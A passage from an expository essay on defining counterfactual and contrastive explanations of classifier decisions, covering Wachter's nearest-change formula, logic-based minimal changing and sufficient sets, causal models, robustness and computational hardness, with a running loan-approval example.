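# Contrastive and causal definitions of counterfactual explanation for classifiers: robustness and justification

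## What is being defined: counterfactual explanations of a classifier's decision

A counterfactual explanation of a classifier's decision states what would have had to be different for the classifier to decide otherwise. The usual example is a loan decision. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026), Alice learns that she is not eligible for a loan. Her annual income of $20,000 answers the question "why", while the fact that she would have been eligible with $35,000 answers the question "why not" and also gives her a goal.

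Researchers broadly agree that a counterfactual explanation should show how the outcome could change, but Amgoud and Cooper note that the field has no single definition. One large disagreement is about the role of causes. On one view, an explanation needs only the classifier and a comparison between two inputs, such as a loan application that is refused and one that would be approved. On the other, the features it names must be causes, or the change it describes must respect how the features cause one another.

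### A lender's rule

A classifier is a function that takes a list of values, one for each of a fixed set of features, and assigns the list to one of several classes. The instance is the particular list whose classification somebody wants explained. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) count decision trees, random forests and neural networks as classifiers, since the definition doesn't depend on how the function works inside. Like Amgoud and Cooper, they also require that every class be assigned to at least one input. Without this condition, someone could ask why the classifier did not choose a class that it never assigns, and no change to the input would answer the question.

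Take a lender who looks at three yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has a steady job, a deposit, and a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the applicant does not). The lender approves anyone who has both a steady job and a deposit, and anyone who has a guarantor. With 1 for yes, 0 for no, ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the rule is:

approve = (job ∧ deposit) ∨ guarantor

Eight different applicants are possible, and the rule approves five of them. Three are worth naming.

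| Applicant | Steady job | Deposit | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | refused |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | approved |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | approved |

Applicant A would get the loan with a deposit or with a guarantor. Applicant C would lose it without the job or without the deposit. But no single change would make Applicant B lose the loan, because the guarantor is enough alone, and so are the job and the deposit together. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that two or more present conditions would each have been enough for the outcome.

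Both sides of the disagreement about causes use the same rule. Ignatiev and colleagues use it, with A's values as the instance, to illustrate explanations that involve no causal model. Halpern (2015) uses it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* for a story about causation, in which a prisoner dies if one person loads a second person's gun and the second person shoots, or if a third person loads and shoots.

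### Why this rather than that

A refused loan applicant who asks "why?" usually means "why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" The philosopher Peter Lipton called the outcome that occurred the "fact" and the alternative it is compared with the "foil". A loan decision has only two outcomes, so the foil is obvious, but in general there can be several possible foils. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller's survey of philosophy and psychology for AI researchers, gives the example of explaining why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since the heat explains that equally well.

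Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, applies the point to a toy classifier of insects and spiders. The classifier labels an image "bee" when the animal has six legs, five eyes, compound eyes, a stinger and four wings. A fly has the same legs and eyes but no stinger and only two wings. Answering "why a bee?" with no foil requires all five features, but answering "why a bee rather than a fly?" requires only the stinger and the number of wings. Someone who knows only the number of wings can still give a satisfactory partial answer to the second question.

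Miller also distinguishes two similar questions. A might ask why the lender refused the application rather than approving it, where the approval is imaginary, or why the lender refused A but approved C, where both decisions are real. Comparing A with C answers both questions because A and C differ only in the deposit. Comparing A with B might not, because they differ in both the deposit and the guarantor, though either one alone would have been enough for A to be approved.

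Lipton's own account of these questions was causal. Under his "difference condition", anyone explaining why P happened rather than Q must cite something that helped to cause P and had no counterpart among the events that led to not-Q. Much of the work on classifiers kept the comparison but dropped the requirement that the difference be a cause. "Contrastive" and "causal" were never opposites in the philosophy from which computer scientists borrowed the terms.

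### Causal models and interventions

To say that a feature is a cause, we need to know which variables depend on which. These dependencies are usually described by a structural causal model, a set of variables with an equation for each one stating how the others and some background conditions determine it. Halpern, who sets out the standard version, calls the background conditions exogenous variables. Their values come from outside the model, and one setting of all of them is a context. If the equations contain no loops, each context determines the value of every variable, and solving the equations in order gives those values.

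Suppose that the only background conditions for the lender's applicants are whether an employer offers permanent work, whether the rent is low, and whether a relative is willing to sign.

- job = permanent work on offer
- deposit = job ∧ low rent
- guarantor = willing relative
- approve = (job ∧ deposit) ∨ guarantor

In the second equation, a person saves a deposit only if they have both a steady job and a low rent. In Applicant C's context, work is on offer, rent is low, and no relative is willing to be a guarantor. Solving the equations from top to bottom shows that C has a job and a deposit, has no guarantor, and is approved.

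An intervention sets a variable to a value by replacing its equation and leaving the other equations as they are. If job is set to 0 in C's context, the first equation becomes job = 0, the deposit disappears along with the job, and the lender refuses. If deposit is set to 0 instead, the lender also refuses, but the job stays, because the equation for job does not include deposit. The equals sign in these models works in one direction, more like an instruction to compute than an equation in algebra. In Halpern's example, Y = X − U does not follow from X = U + Y.

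A bare comparison of inputs would change only the entry for C's job, which gives (0,1,0), an applicant with savings and no job. The causal model gives (0,0,0) instead. The lender refuses both, even though they are different hypothetical applicants, but under some other rules the decisions would differ too.

The causal model requires assumptions beyond the lender's rule. Anyone with access to the rule can check it, but the equation for the deposit is a claim about how people come to have savings, and it could be wrong. The choice of variables also matters. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, grants that this choice is to some extent subjective and that different models of the same situation can lead to different conclusions about what caused what. A definition of actual causes (events that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion) identifies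 causes only relative to a model and a context.

### Three things "causal" can mean

The word "causal" covers at least three different relations in writing about classifiers, and quite a few arguments go wrong by sliding between them.

The least demanding causal reading is that input features cause the model's output. For example, changing the deposit entry on A's form from 0 to 1 changes the decision. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) treats the trained classifier as the structural causal model and the features as potential causes of the prediction. For simplicity, it assumes that any feature can change without affecting the others. On this reading, even a bare comparison of inputs conveys causal information, and obtaining it requires no knowledge beyond the classifier.

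Features can also cause one another in the world, as the job helps to produce the deposit, but the lender's software does not represent these relations. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021) observes that in most applications nobody knows them. It describes a way to stay neutral about them by distinguishing the feature values that go into the model from the true values. Someone can change the "job" box on a form and leave the "deposit" box alone, regardless of how losing a job would affect a real person's savings.

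A separate question is whether a feature causes the real outcome that the model tries to predict. The lender cares about repayment and approves people whose features are associated with it. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) uses the old example of ice cream and drownings. A model fitted to summer data will predict more drownings if someone raises the figure for ice-cream sales, even though ice-cream sales don't cause drownings.

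The gap has practical consequences for recourse, the actions a person can take to obtain a better decision. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) distinguishes acceptance, where the prediction changes, from improvement, where the underlying state of affairs changes. Suppose a deposit predicts repayment mainly because careful people save. If A borrows a deposit from a cousin, the lender approves the loan, but A is no more likely to repay than before. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) compares three kinds of recommendation: the closest input with a different prediction, the easiest action that changes the prediction after accounting for effects among features, and actions that aim to improve the real outcome. The first two can involve changing features that are only symptoms of being qualified, while the third involves changing only causes of the outcome.

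*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) calls the difference between the causal structure of the model and that of the phenomenon crucial but easily overlooked. It may be overlooked partly because it doesn't show up in the simplest examples. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) points out that if the features are independent of one another, very different causal notions become indistinguishable. With the lender's rule, for example, if no equation links the job to the deposit, changing an entry on the form always gives the same list of features as intervening on the applicant's life.

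### A muddle of terms

Researchers disagree on how "contrastive" and "counterfactual" relate, and some use the terms interchangeably. For example, *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) opens a passage headed "Counterfactual explanations" by defining a contrastive explanation. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) objects to this practice. It uses "counterfactual" for explanations of whether intervening on a cause changes an effect, and "contrastive" for those that answer "why x rather than y?" *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) also distinguishes the terms, but differently. There, a contrastive explanation describes why one event occurred and not another, and a counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change in the input that would produce the other event. Miller's survey reserves "counterfactual" for the hypothetical case in which a cause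 is absent, and "foil" for the outcome that did not happen.

Logicians define contrastive and counterfactual explanations exactly, but they disagree about which is stronger. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) defines a contrastive explanation as a counterfactual explanation that meets an extra requirement, and the two coincide when the explanation names a single feature value. Ignatiev and colleagues treat the counterfactual explanation as stronger. Their contrastive explanation of A's refusal names the deposit because an applicant who differs from A only in having a deposit would get the loan. Their counterfactual explanation also guarantees that if A had a deposit and kept the job, the loan would be approved with or without a guarantor.

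"Counterfactual" already has a meaning in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments and policies. To avoid confusion, *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) uses "contrastive" throughout, even for the method that Wachter and colleagues called counterfactual, which looks for the nearest input with a different outcome. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) keeps "counterfactual" for both fields and explains how the uses differ. It defines a counterfactual as an if-then statement whose "if" part is untrue. Researchers in causal inference choose the "if" (suppose these patients had not taken the drug) and estimate the "then", usually as an average over a group. To explain a classifier's decision about one person, researchers start with the "then" (suppose the lender had approved) and search for an "if" that would lead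 to it. The "if" they find depends on correlations in the classifier's training data, which may not match real causes.

This last point is a good reason for caution with the word, but not a decisive one. "Counterfactual explanation" is now the common name, and it can cover any statement of what would have had to differ for the classifier to give another outcome. A contrastive definition uses only the classifier and a comparison of inputs, whereas a causal definition requires either that the features named in the explanation be causes in a stated causal model or that the change described be consistent with such a model.

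### What "robust" can mean

"Robust" is also ambiguous. When Miller reports that Halpern considers his revised definition of cause "more robust", the phrase describes the definition's verdicts on test cases. Halpern doubts that anyone can prove a definition of causation right, so researchers test definitions on stories to see whether the answers are sensible. A definition has verdict robustness if its answers stay sensible when a story changes slightly. Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions can fail this test. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, then under those definitions A's voters, but not B's, are causes of the victory. If the story also includes a third candidate who receives no votes, B's two voters become causes of A's win as well. Halpern's revision removes that result.

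Explanations of a single classifier's decisions have input stability if a small change in the instance changes the explanation only a little. They lack it if two applicants whose incomes differ by a few dollars get quite different advice, one to earn more and the other to pay off a credit card. A definition could do well on every philosopher's test case and still allow such instability, since the test cases vary the story and seldom compare neighbouring inputs.

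The machine-learning literature also calls an explanation robust when it withstands changes in the model. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) describes explanations of this kind, in which the recommended change still produces the desired outcome under a set of plausible variations of the classifier. An applicant who spends a year saving for a deposit would want this, since the lender may have retrained the system by then. Shmueli and colleagues list the same property as "stability".

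## The nearest input with a different outcome

In the best-known contrastive definition, an explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would change the outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* for people affected by automated decisions. The explanation states that the classifier would have returned a different score if certain variables, such as income, had had specified new values and all the others had stayed the same. Many such statements are true of any one decision, and the ideal one changes the values as little as possible.

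### The formula

Training a classifier usually means adjusting its internal weights until its outputs match a fixed set of examples. Wachter and colleagues turn this around: they keep the weights fixed and adjust the input until the output matches the one the person wanted. Let x be the person's actual input, f(x′) the score that the classifier gives to an altered input x′, and y′ the desired score. The search looks for the x′ that minimises

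λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term penalizes missing the desired score, d is the distance between the altered input and the original, and λ sets the weight of that penalty relative to distance. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. Since the search can get stuck at an x′ that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as additional explanations.

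The distance they suggest is

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The distance is found by dividing the size of the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and adding up the results. The MAD of income, for example, is the median gap between each person's income and the median income. A change therefore counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Using medians stops a few very high incomes from distorting the scale, and adding absolute changes rather than squared ones tends to give explanations that alter only one or two features.

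One of their tests used a classifier that estimates the risk of diabetes from eight variables, including age and body mass index. They looked for changes that would give each woman in the data a risk score of 0.5. One woman would score 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level were 154.3. For another, both insulin and blood glucose had to change.

### The case for leaving causes out

Wachter and colleagues judge explanations by whether they help a person understand why a decision was made, give grounds to contest it, and show what to change to get a better result next time. They argue that none of this requires explaining the classifier's internal workings. A large network may have millions of interacting parameters, which nobody could convey to a lay person, and its owner may want to keep them secret. A counterfactual describes how the decision depends on facts outside the classifier, such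 as income. One small network they tested, with three inputs, had 941 weights, yet each of its explanations fits in a sentence.

Defining a counterfactual explanation as the nearest input with a different outcome requires no causal model, and part of the justification for this comes from the theory of knowledge. Suppose Anna trusts Ben more because he is a Capricorn. The statement "Anna would trust Ben less if he were not a Capricorn" correctly explains her belief without implying that star signs make people trustworthy. Similarly, a statement about what would change a lender's decision can be true whether or not the feature it names has any real connection with repayment.

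Wachter and colleagues' other reasons for not requiring a causal model are practical. An applicant may use an explanation to check the lender's records. If a clerk typed the wrong income, the mistake affects only that entry, so it makes sense to treat the features as independent. An accurate causal model of features such as age, body mass index and number of pregnancies would also be very hard to build and to explain to the public. Wachter and colleagues grant that a doctor choosing a treatment might want a causal model.

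The argument about errors works well for contesting a decision but less well for getting a better one, because an applicant who finds a new job changes more than one entry on the form. Wachter and colleagues partly recognise this when they suggest combining a change in income with a change of career to keep an explanation realistic.

### How the scale chooses the explanation

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who would have succeeded with 10,000 more in income or 4,000 more in savings. If the MAD is 20,000 for income and 5,000 for savings, the distances are:

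- income: 10,000 / 20,000 = 0.5
- savings: 4,000 / 5,000 = 0.8

The explanation names income. If the lender calculated the MADs from a different group of people, whose incomes are closer together, the MAD for income could be 10,000. The distance for income would then rise to 1.0 while the distance for savings stayed at 0.8, so the explanation would name savings, even though neither the applicant nor the lender's rule had changed. The switch happens when the income MAD falls below 12,500.

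The MAD measures how much people differ from one another, not how easily one of them can change. Incomes may vary widely because people have different occupations, but this doesn't make a rise of 10,000 any easier for a particular nurse to get. Wachter and colleagues call their distance a sensible first choice that people should refine for each task. They also accept that the smallest change may not be the most helpful to know about, and recommend giving several explanations. In this example, telling the applicant about both income and savings would solve most of the problem.

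Their own experiments show how much the choice matters. They trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT), then asked what would give each student an average prediction. One white student had a GPA of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. Three different distances gave three answers:

| Distance | New GPA | New LSAT score |
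|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, no scaling | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

Without scaling, one grade point counts as much as one exam point, so the search mostly changes the GPA and ends up with an impossible value. Once the program could use only the two recorded values for race, all three versions changed race to "white" for both black students in the sample. This result did not depend on the distance, and it is evidence that the predictions depended on race. An explanation that leaves race unchanged would not be evidence that they didn't, because the distance can keep a cause out of the explanation.

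The MAD formula usually fails for yes-or-no features. Unless people split exactly evenly, more than half have the same value, so the MAD is 0 and the formula divides by zero. Someone has to choose another scale, and the simplest is to count the changed features. Applicant A has a job but no deposit or guarantor. Under the lender's rule from the previous section, either of two single changes would lead to approval, and both have a distance of 1.

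### From closest worlds to closest data points

Wachter and colleagues call the nearest change the "closest possible world", a phrase from philosophers' work on what makes "if" sentences true. Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, starts with a test for whether to believe such a sentence. A person adds the "if" part to their beliefs, adjusts the others only as far as consistency requires, and considers whether the "then" part is true. To define truth rather than belief, he replaces the person's beliefs with a possible world, a complete way things could be. "If A, then B" is true if B is true in the world where A is true and that otherwise differs least from the actual world.

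David Lewis developed a similar account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019). His account allows several worlds to be equally close, in which case B must be true in all of them. It also allows there to be no closest world, because worlds might get closer and closer without end. Both can happen with data points. Applicant A's two options are equally close. And if a lender approves every income above $40,000, but not $40,000 itself, then $40,000.01 is close, $40,000.001 is closer, and no approved income is the closest unless incomes are rounded to whole cents.

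*A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* defines a counterfactual conditional like Lewis's for classifiers with binary features. The closest inputs are those that share the most feature values with the instance. When the number of features is finite, this conditional meets all the conditions of Lewis's system.

However, closeness plays a different role in the two settings. For Stalnaker and Lewis, it determines whether a conditional is true. In Wachter and colleagues' definition, the explanation specifies every changed value and keeps the rest fixed, so the classifier alone determines the outcome. Distance only determines which of the true conditionals the applicant is given. For example, "If your income were a million higher, you would get the loan" may be just as true as the sentence about 10,000.

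Closeness also measures something different. In 1975 Kit Fine raised a problem for Lewis with a story about President Nixon and a button that launches nuclear missiles. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he pressed it and a short circuit stopped the missiles looks much more like ours than a world after a nuclear war does. Lewis replied with a ranking of what matters for closeness:

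1. avoiding large violations of the laws of nature
2. matching the actual world exactly over as much of space and time as possible
3. avoiding small violations of the laws
4. approximate similarity in particular facts, which has little or no importance

On this ranking the war follows, because preventing it would take an extra small miracle.

A distance between data points measures approximate similarity in particular facts, which Lewis ranked last among his criteria for comparing worlds. Data points have no laws or history to compare. In the closest world where Applicant C never had the job, there is no deposit either, but the closest data point without the job still includes the deposit. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, adds that Lewis counted a counterfactual as causal only if it linked separate events and was true under his ordering of worlds. So an explanation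 isn't causal in Lewis's sense just because it uses the idea of distance.

In return, the data-point version gives a definite answer. Lewis's ranking also has counterexamples. Suppose you decline to bet on heads and the coin lands heads. "If you had bet, you would have won" sounds true, but it is true only if the closest world keeps the result of the toss, which is the kind of particular fact that the ranking treats as unimportant. Kment's *Counterfactuals and Explanation* describes the usual view of closeness as a weighting of different respects of similarity, and gives further counterexamples to Lewis's weights. MADs are also weights on respects of similarity. Anyone with the data can calculate them, but this doesn't make them the right weights.

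### Explanations and attacks

An adversarial example is an input that resembles real data but that a classifier gets wrong, often because somebody has altered it slightly for that purpose. In one well-known case, an image classifier labels a turtle as a rifle. Methods for producing such inputs often solve the same problem as the formula above, which is to find the smallest change that alters the class. Wachter and colleagues say that an adversarial example is essentially a counterfactual under another name.

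The similarity is awkward for their definition. If an invisible change to some pixels turns "turtle" into "rifle", the definition appears to count that change as an explanation of the original label, although nobody would learn from it why the classifier labelled the image "turtle". Wachter and colleagues reply that attacks typically use unsuitable distances, which lead to tiny changes in many variables. They add that the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, whereas a good counterfactual has to be a possible world as well as a close one. They accept that this needs more research before counterfactuals can reliably explain image classifiers.

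Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, reviews this reply and finds it insufficient. He agrees with Browne and Swift's earlier objection that a poorly chosen distance still produces an explanation, though a less relevant one. Attackers can also use realistic inputs, which are harder to detect. Browne and Swift attribute the difference to meaning, since people understand "income" but not the brightness of one pixel. Freiesleben rejects this too, because other researchers had produced adversarial examples for tables of meaningful features and sensible counterfactuals for images.

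Freiesleben's own argument starts with a perfect classifier, which gives the true label to every input that has one. This classifier has no adversarial examples, but it still has counterfactual explanations. For an image of a 3, the search might return a similar image that really is a 9. The two concepts must therefore differ, and Freiesleben identifies the true label as the main difference. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual explanation need not be.

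A smaller difference is that an attack can change the input more than necessary and still be an attack, perhaps even one that works better against other models, while a counterfactual explanation that does so can mislead. Suppose the nearest approved input differs from a woman's application only in income, and a slightly more distant one also changes her gender to male. If the lender shows her the second, she will think her gender counted against her, even if it made no difference.

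Freiesleben also explains why the same search tends to produce explanations for loan applications and attacks for images. The training data cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images, so a nearby image that gets a different label is likely to be one on which the classifier is unreliable. This is less likely for tables with a few features, and their users often add constraints that keep the altered input realistic.

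The argument from the perfect classifier shows that the concepts are different, but the true label is harder to use for loans than for handwritten digits. Anyone can see whether an altered digit is a 9. A loan applicant's true label presumably depends on whether they would repay, and nobody knows whether a hypothetical applicant with 10,000 more in income would do so.

The same sentence can also both explain a decision and show how to attack the classifier. In another of Freiesleben's examples, a lender's system has learned that people with more pets are more likely to repay, and an applicant gets a loan by claiming two pets that she doesn't have. "With two more pets, you would have been approved" could satisfy the nearest-change definition. It would help someone contest the decision, because it reveals a silly rule, but it would be worthless as advice on becoming a better borrower.

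### How hard the nearest input is to find

The definition asks for the nearest input, but for many classifiers no known efficient method always finds it. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* collects the results so far. The problem can be solved efficiently for a single decision tree and for a single perceptron, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. "Efficiently" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The problem is NP-hard for ordinary neural networks and for ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models, even when those models are perceptrons. An efficient method for any NP-hard problem would give efficient methods for a huge range of other problems, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

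A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an input according to the most similar examples in its data. With continuous features, finding the nearest counterfactual for such a classifier is easy under ordinary straight-line distance and hard under a distance that adds up absolute changes, such as the one Wachter and colleagues recommend.

Even an approximate answer can be hard to guarantee. The paper's new theorems show that, unless every NP problem can be solved efficiently, no efficient method can guarantee a total penalty (the miss plus the weighted size of the change) within even an exponentially large factor of the lowest possible. The theorems concern the formula of Wachter and colleagues with yes-or-no features, and cover neural networks with one hidden layer, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour models. The proofs convert a standard logic puzzle into a model, so that an efficient method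 with such a guarantee would also solve the puzzle.

These theorems are less of an obstacle for a lender with past approvals on file. If a rejected application has 20 yes-or-no features and the distance counts changed entries, every approved input is between 1 and 20 changes away, so any past approval is at most 20 times as far away as the nearest approved input. The theorems also cover models for which nobody knows an input that gets the desired score, and finding one is itself a hard problem.

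They are also worst-case results, and the paper notes that continuous features remain largely unexplored. It found no results for definitions that use a causal model. In practice, programs use shortcuts that find an input with the desired outcome but don't guarantee that it is the nearest, and people often find these inputs useful. The paper suggests that researchers should mostly aim for reasonably good explanations instead of the best ones, while accepting that some applications may need exact answers, which would rule out certain classifiers.

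Accepting a near input instead of the nearest one brings back the problem of unnecessary changes, such as the change of gender in Freiesleben's example. A program can remove many of these changes with little computation by restoring the changed features to their original values one at a time, and keeping each restoration if the classifier still gives the desired outcome.

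## The smallest set of features that can change the outcome

Wachter and colleagues' definition requires a distance measure, and the choice of measure can determine which explanation an applicant gets. Researchers who analyse classifiers with formal logic don't use a distance measure. They ask only which features would have to change, not by how much.

Let v be the instance and κ(x) the class of an input x.

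- A set of features C is a changing set if some input x agrees with v on every feature outside C and κ(x) ≠ κ(v).
- A set of features S is a sufficient set if every input x that agrees with v on the features in S has κ(x) = κ(v).

Either kind of set is minimal if removing any feature would disqualify it. Logicians call a minimal changing set a contrastive explanation (CXp) and a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation (AXp). They use a CXp to explain why the classifier didn't give another outcome, and an AXp to explain why it gave this one.

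Here are both for the lender who approves anyone with a job and a deposit, or with a guarantor. Applicant D, who has none of the three, has not appeared before.

| Applicant | Has | Decision | Minimal changing sets | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | job | refused | {deposit}, {guarantor} | {deposit, guarantor} |
| B | job, deposit, guarantor | approved | {job, guarantor}, {deposit, guarantor} | {job, deposit}, {guarantor} |
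| C | job, deposit | approved | {job}, {deposit} | {job, deposit} |
| D | nothing | refused | {guarantor}, {job, deposit} | {job, guarantor}, {deposit, guarantor} |

The definition copes with the overdetermination in Applicant B's case by naming pairs of features, as does Halpern's 2015 definition of an actual cause.

A set of changes can be minimal without having the fewest features, as Applicant D's case shows. A guarantor would be enough for D, and so would a job and a deposit together. The pair is minimal because neither the job nor the deposit is enough alone. A nearest-change explanation that measured distance by the number of changed features would mention only the guarantor, which doesn't help someone whose relatives won't sign.

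### How each family determines the other

In every row of the table, each changing set shares a feature with each sufficient set, as it must. Suppose a changing set and a sufficient set had no feature in common. Some input with a different class differs from the instance only inside the changing set. That input would agree with the instance on the whole sufficient set, so it would have the same class as the instance, which is a contradiction.

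Conversely, if a set is not sufficient, some input agrees with the instance on that set but gets a different class. The features on which the input and the instance differ form a changing set that shares no feature with the original set. So a set is sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with every changing set, which is called being a hitting set of the changing sets. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the minimal changing sets, and by the same argument the minimal changing sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets.

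Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved this differently, using Raymond Reiter's theory of fault diagnosis from the 1980s. They combine the instance's feature values with the false claim that it has a different class, which produces a contradiction. A minimal sufficient set is a smallest group of values that keeps the contradiction, and a minimal changing set is a smallest group whose removal ends it. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) extends the result to inputs with some values missing, and *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) extends it to explanations that give a set of values, such as a range of incomes, instead of a single value.

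The relation shows which features matter at all. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a feature belongs to some minimal changing set exactly when it belongs to some minimal sufficient set. The "guarantor" entry on Applicant C's form belongs to no set of either kind, so it is irrelevant to C's approval on either account. A single feature can change the outcome on its own exactly when it appears in every minimal sufficient set. Applicant B's two sufficient sets have no feature in common, so no single feature can change B's outcome.

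It also lets a program list every explanation of both kinds. The 2020 paper did this for tree ensembles trained on six public datasets, including ones about lending and reoffending. This took an average of under three seconds per instance for five datasets and 17 seconds for the other. Changing sets were usually smaller than sufficient sets but more numerous.

In another of its experiments, a tree ensemble learned to tell real handwritten digits from fakes that a neural network had produced. For a real 6, many of the changing sets with just one pixel lay at the edge of the image, where the fakes often had a few grey pixels that the classifier had come to rely on. The complete list of one-pixel changes revealed this flaw, although a single such change, as in an attack, looks like a poor explanation of an image classifier.

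### Other things being equal

Liu and Lorini, in *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems*, express both kinds of set in modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly". They write [X]φ if φ is true of every input that agrees with the instance on the features in X, and ⟨X⟩φ if φ is true of at least one such input. For Applicant A:

- [deposit, guarantor] refused
- ⟨job, guarantor⟩ approved

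The upper formula is true because A needs a deposit or a guarantor, so the lender refuses everyone who, like A, has neither. The lower formula is true because someone with A's job and no guarantor could still have a deposit. Further clauses of the same form make the sets minimal.

Liu and Lorini give the example of an applicant, also called Alice, who is an employed woman renting a flat in the city centre. The lender accepts employed people who are male or own property, so Alice's minimal changing sets are {gender} and {ownership}. They call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender, could change it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when at least one minimal changing set contains only protected features.

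A complete list of minimal changing sets includes every protected feature that would change the decision by itself, whereas a nearest-change explanation can leave one out. The list can still miss indirect discrimination, such as a lender using postcodes as a stand-in for race.

Minimal changing sets also require more than a true "if" sentence. If Applicant C had neither the job nor the deposit, the lender would refuse the loan. But {job, deposit} is not a minimal changing set for C, because losing either one alone would lead to refusal. Liu and Lorini distinguish contrastive explanations from counterfactual ones by this extra requirement that no smaller change would alter the outcome.

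They also argue that most disputes about causation don't arise for a classifier, because it has only inputs and an output, with no variables in between that depend on the inputs and affect the output. The difference between correlation and causation, or whether an explanation must describe a chain of events, matters only in more complicated structures. On this view, contrastive definitions already meet the requirement of Woodward and Hitchcock, two philosophers of causation, that an explanation identify what changes and what stays the same under intervention. The argument is convincing for the lender's rule, but it doesn't cover the applicant's circumstances, where a job helps to produce a deposit.

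### A change with a guarantee

A minimal changing set guarantees only that at least one altered input would get a different class. In a 2026 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues examine two ways to strengthen this guarantee.

One follows Lewis's idea that a conditional is about all the closest worlds. The program finds the smallest number of feature changes that can alter the class, lists every input that does so with that number of changes, and joins the descriptions with "or". For Applicant A this gives

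(job ∧ deposit ∧ ¬guarantor) ∨ (job ∧ ¬deposit ∧ guarantor)

where ¬ means "not". Leaving out whatever A's form already says shortens it to "deposit ∨ guarantor". The drawback is the length of the list, which can grow exponentially with the number of features and can be infinite if features are continuous. Finding the shortest equivalent formula is then another hard problem.

Their alternative is the conjunctive counterfactual. It consists of a set of features to change, γ, together with two other things:

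- a witness y, an input that differs from the instance only on features in γ
- a support δ, a set of other features that keep their present values

Every input with the witness's values on γ and the instance's values on δ must be classified differently from the instance. Features in neither set can take any value. If A gets a deposit, the support is {job}, because the guarantor no longer matters. If A finds a guarantor instead, the support is empty, because approval is certain.

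This is useful to someone who needs a year to act on the advice, since their other circumstances may change in the meantime. A can see from the support that giving up the job to care for a relative would undo the benefit of saving for a deposit.

Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the new definition picks out the same features as the old one. The witness is one of the inputs that the guarantee covers, so it has a different class, which makes γ a changing set. Conversely, for any changing set, we can choose an input that shows it to be one and put all the remaining features into the support. The guarantee then covers only that input, so it holds trivially. Since the same sets satisfy both definitions, the minimal sets are also the same. The only new parts of the explanation are therefore the witness and the support, and a support that contains every other feature adds no guarantee.

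So the method has to search for a small support. It has two stages and relies on a solver, a program that can check statements about all possible inputs at once.

1. Start with all the features as the changing set. For each feature in turn, ask whether the outcome could still change if that feature also kept its present value. If it could, remove the feature from the set and save the input that the solver found as the witness.
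2. Fix every value of the witness. For each feature outside the changing set, ask whether the witness's class would still be certain if that feature could take any value. If it would, free the feature. Those that remain fixed are the support.

The second stage can skip the features in the changing set, because freeing any of them would leave the witness's class uncertain. If the class were still certain with one of them free, that feature could return to its original value without losing the new outcome, so the changing set would not have been minimal. Each stage therefore needs at most one check per feature, although a single check can take a long time for a complicated model.

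The method uses no distance, but it must test the features in some order. If it tests A's features in the order job, deposit, guarantor, it removes the job and the deposit and ends with {guarantor}. If it tests the guarantor first, it ends with {deposit}, supported by {job}. An arbitrary order can therefore determine which explanation A receives, much as the scale does in a nearest-change explanation. Listing all the minimal changing sets avoids this, but it takes more computation and gives a longer answer.

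### How it performs on 3,755 predictions

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 21 public datasets with 7 to 60 features. For each dataset they trained a tree ensemble and a small neural network, then explained the same 3,755 predictions with both. Each explanation had a five-minute time limit.

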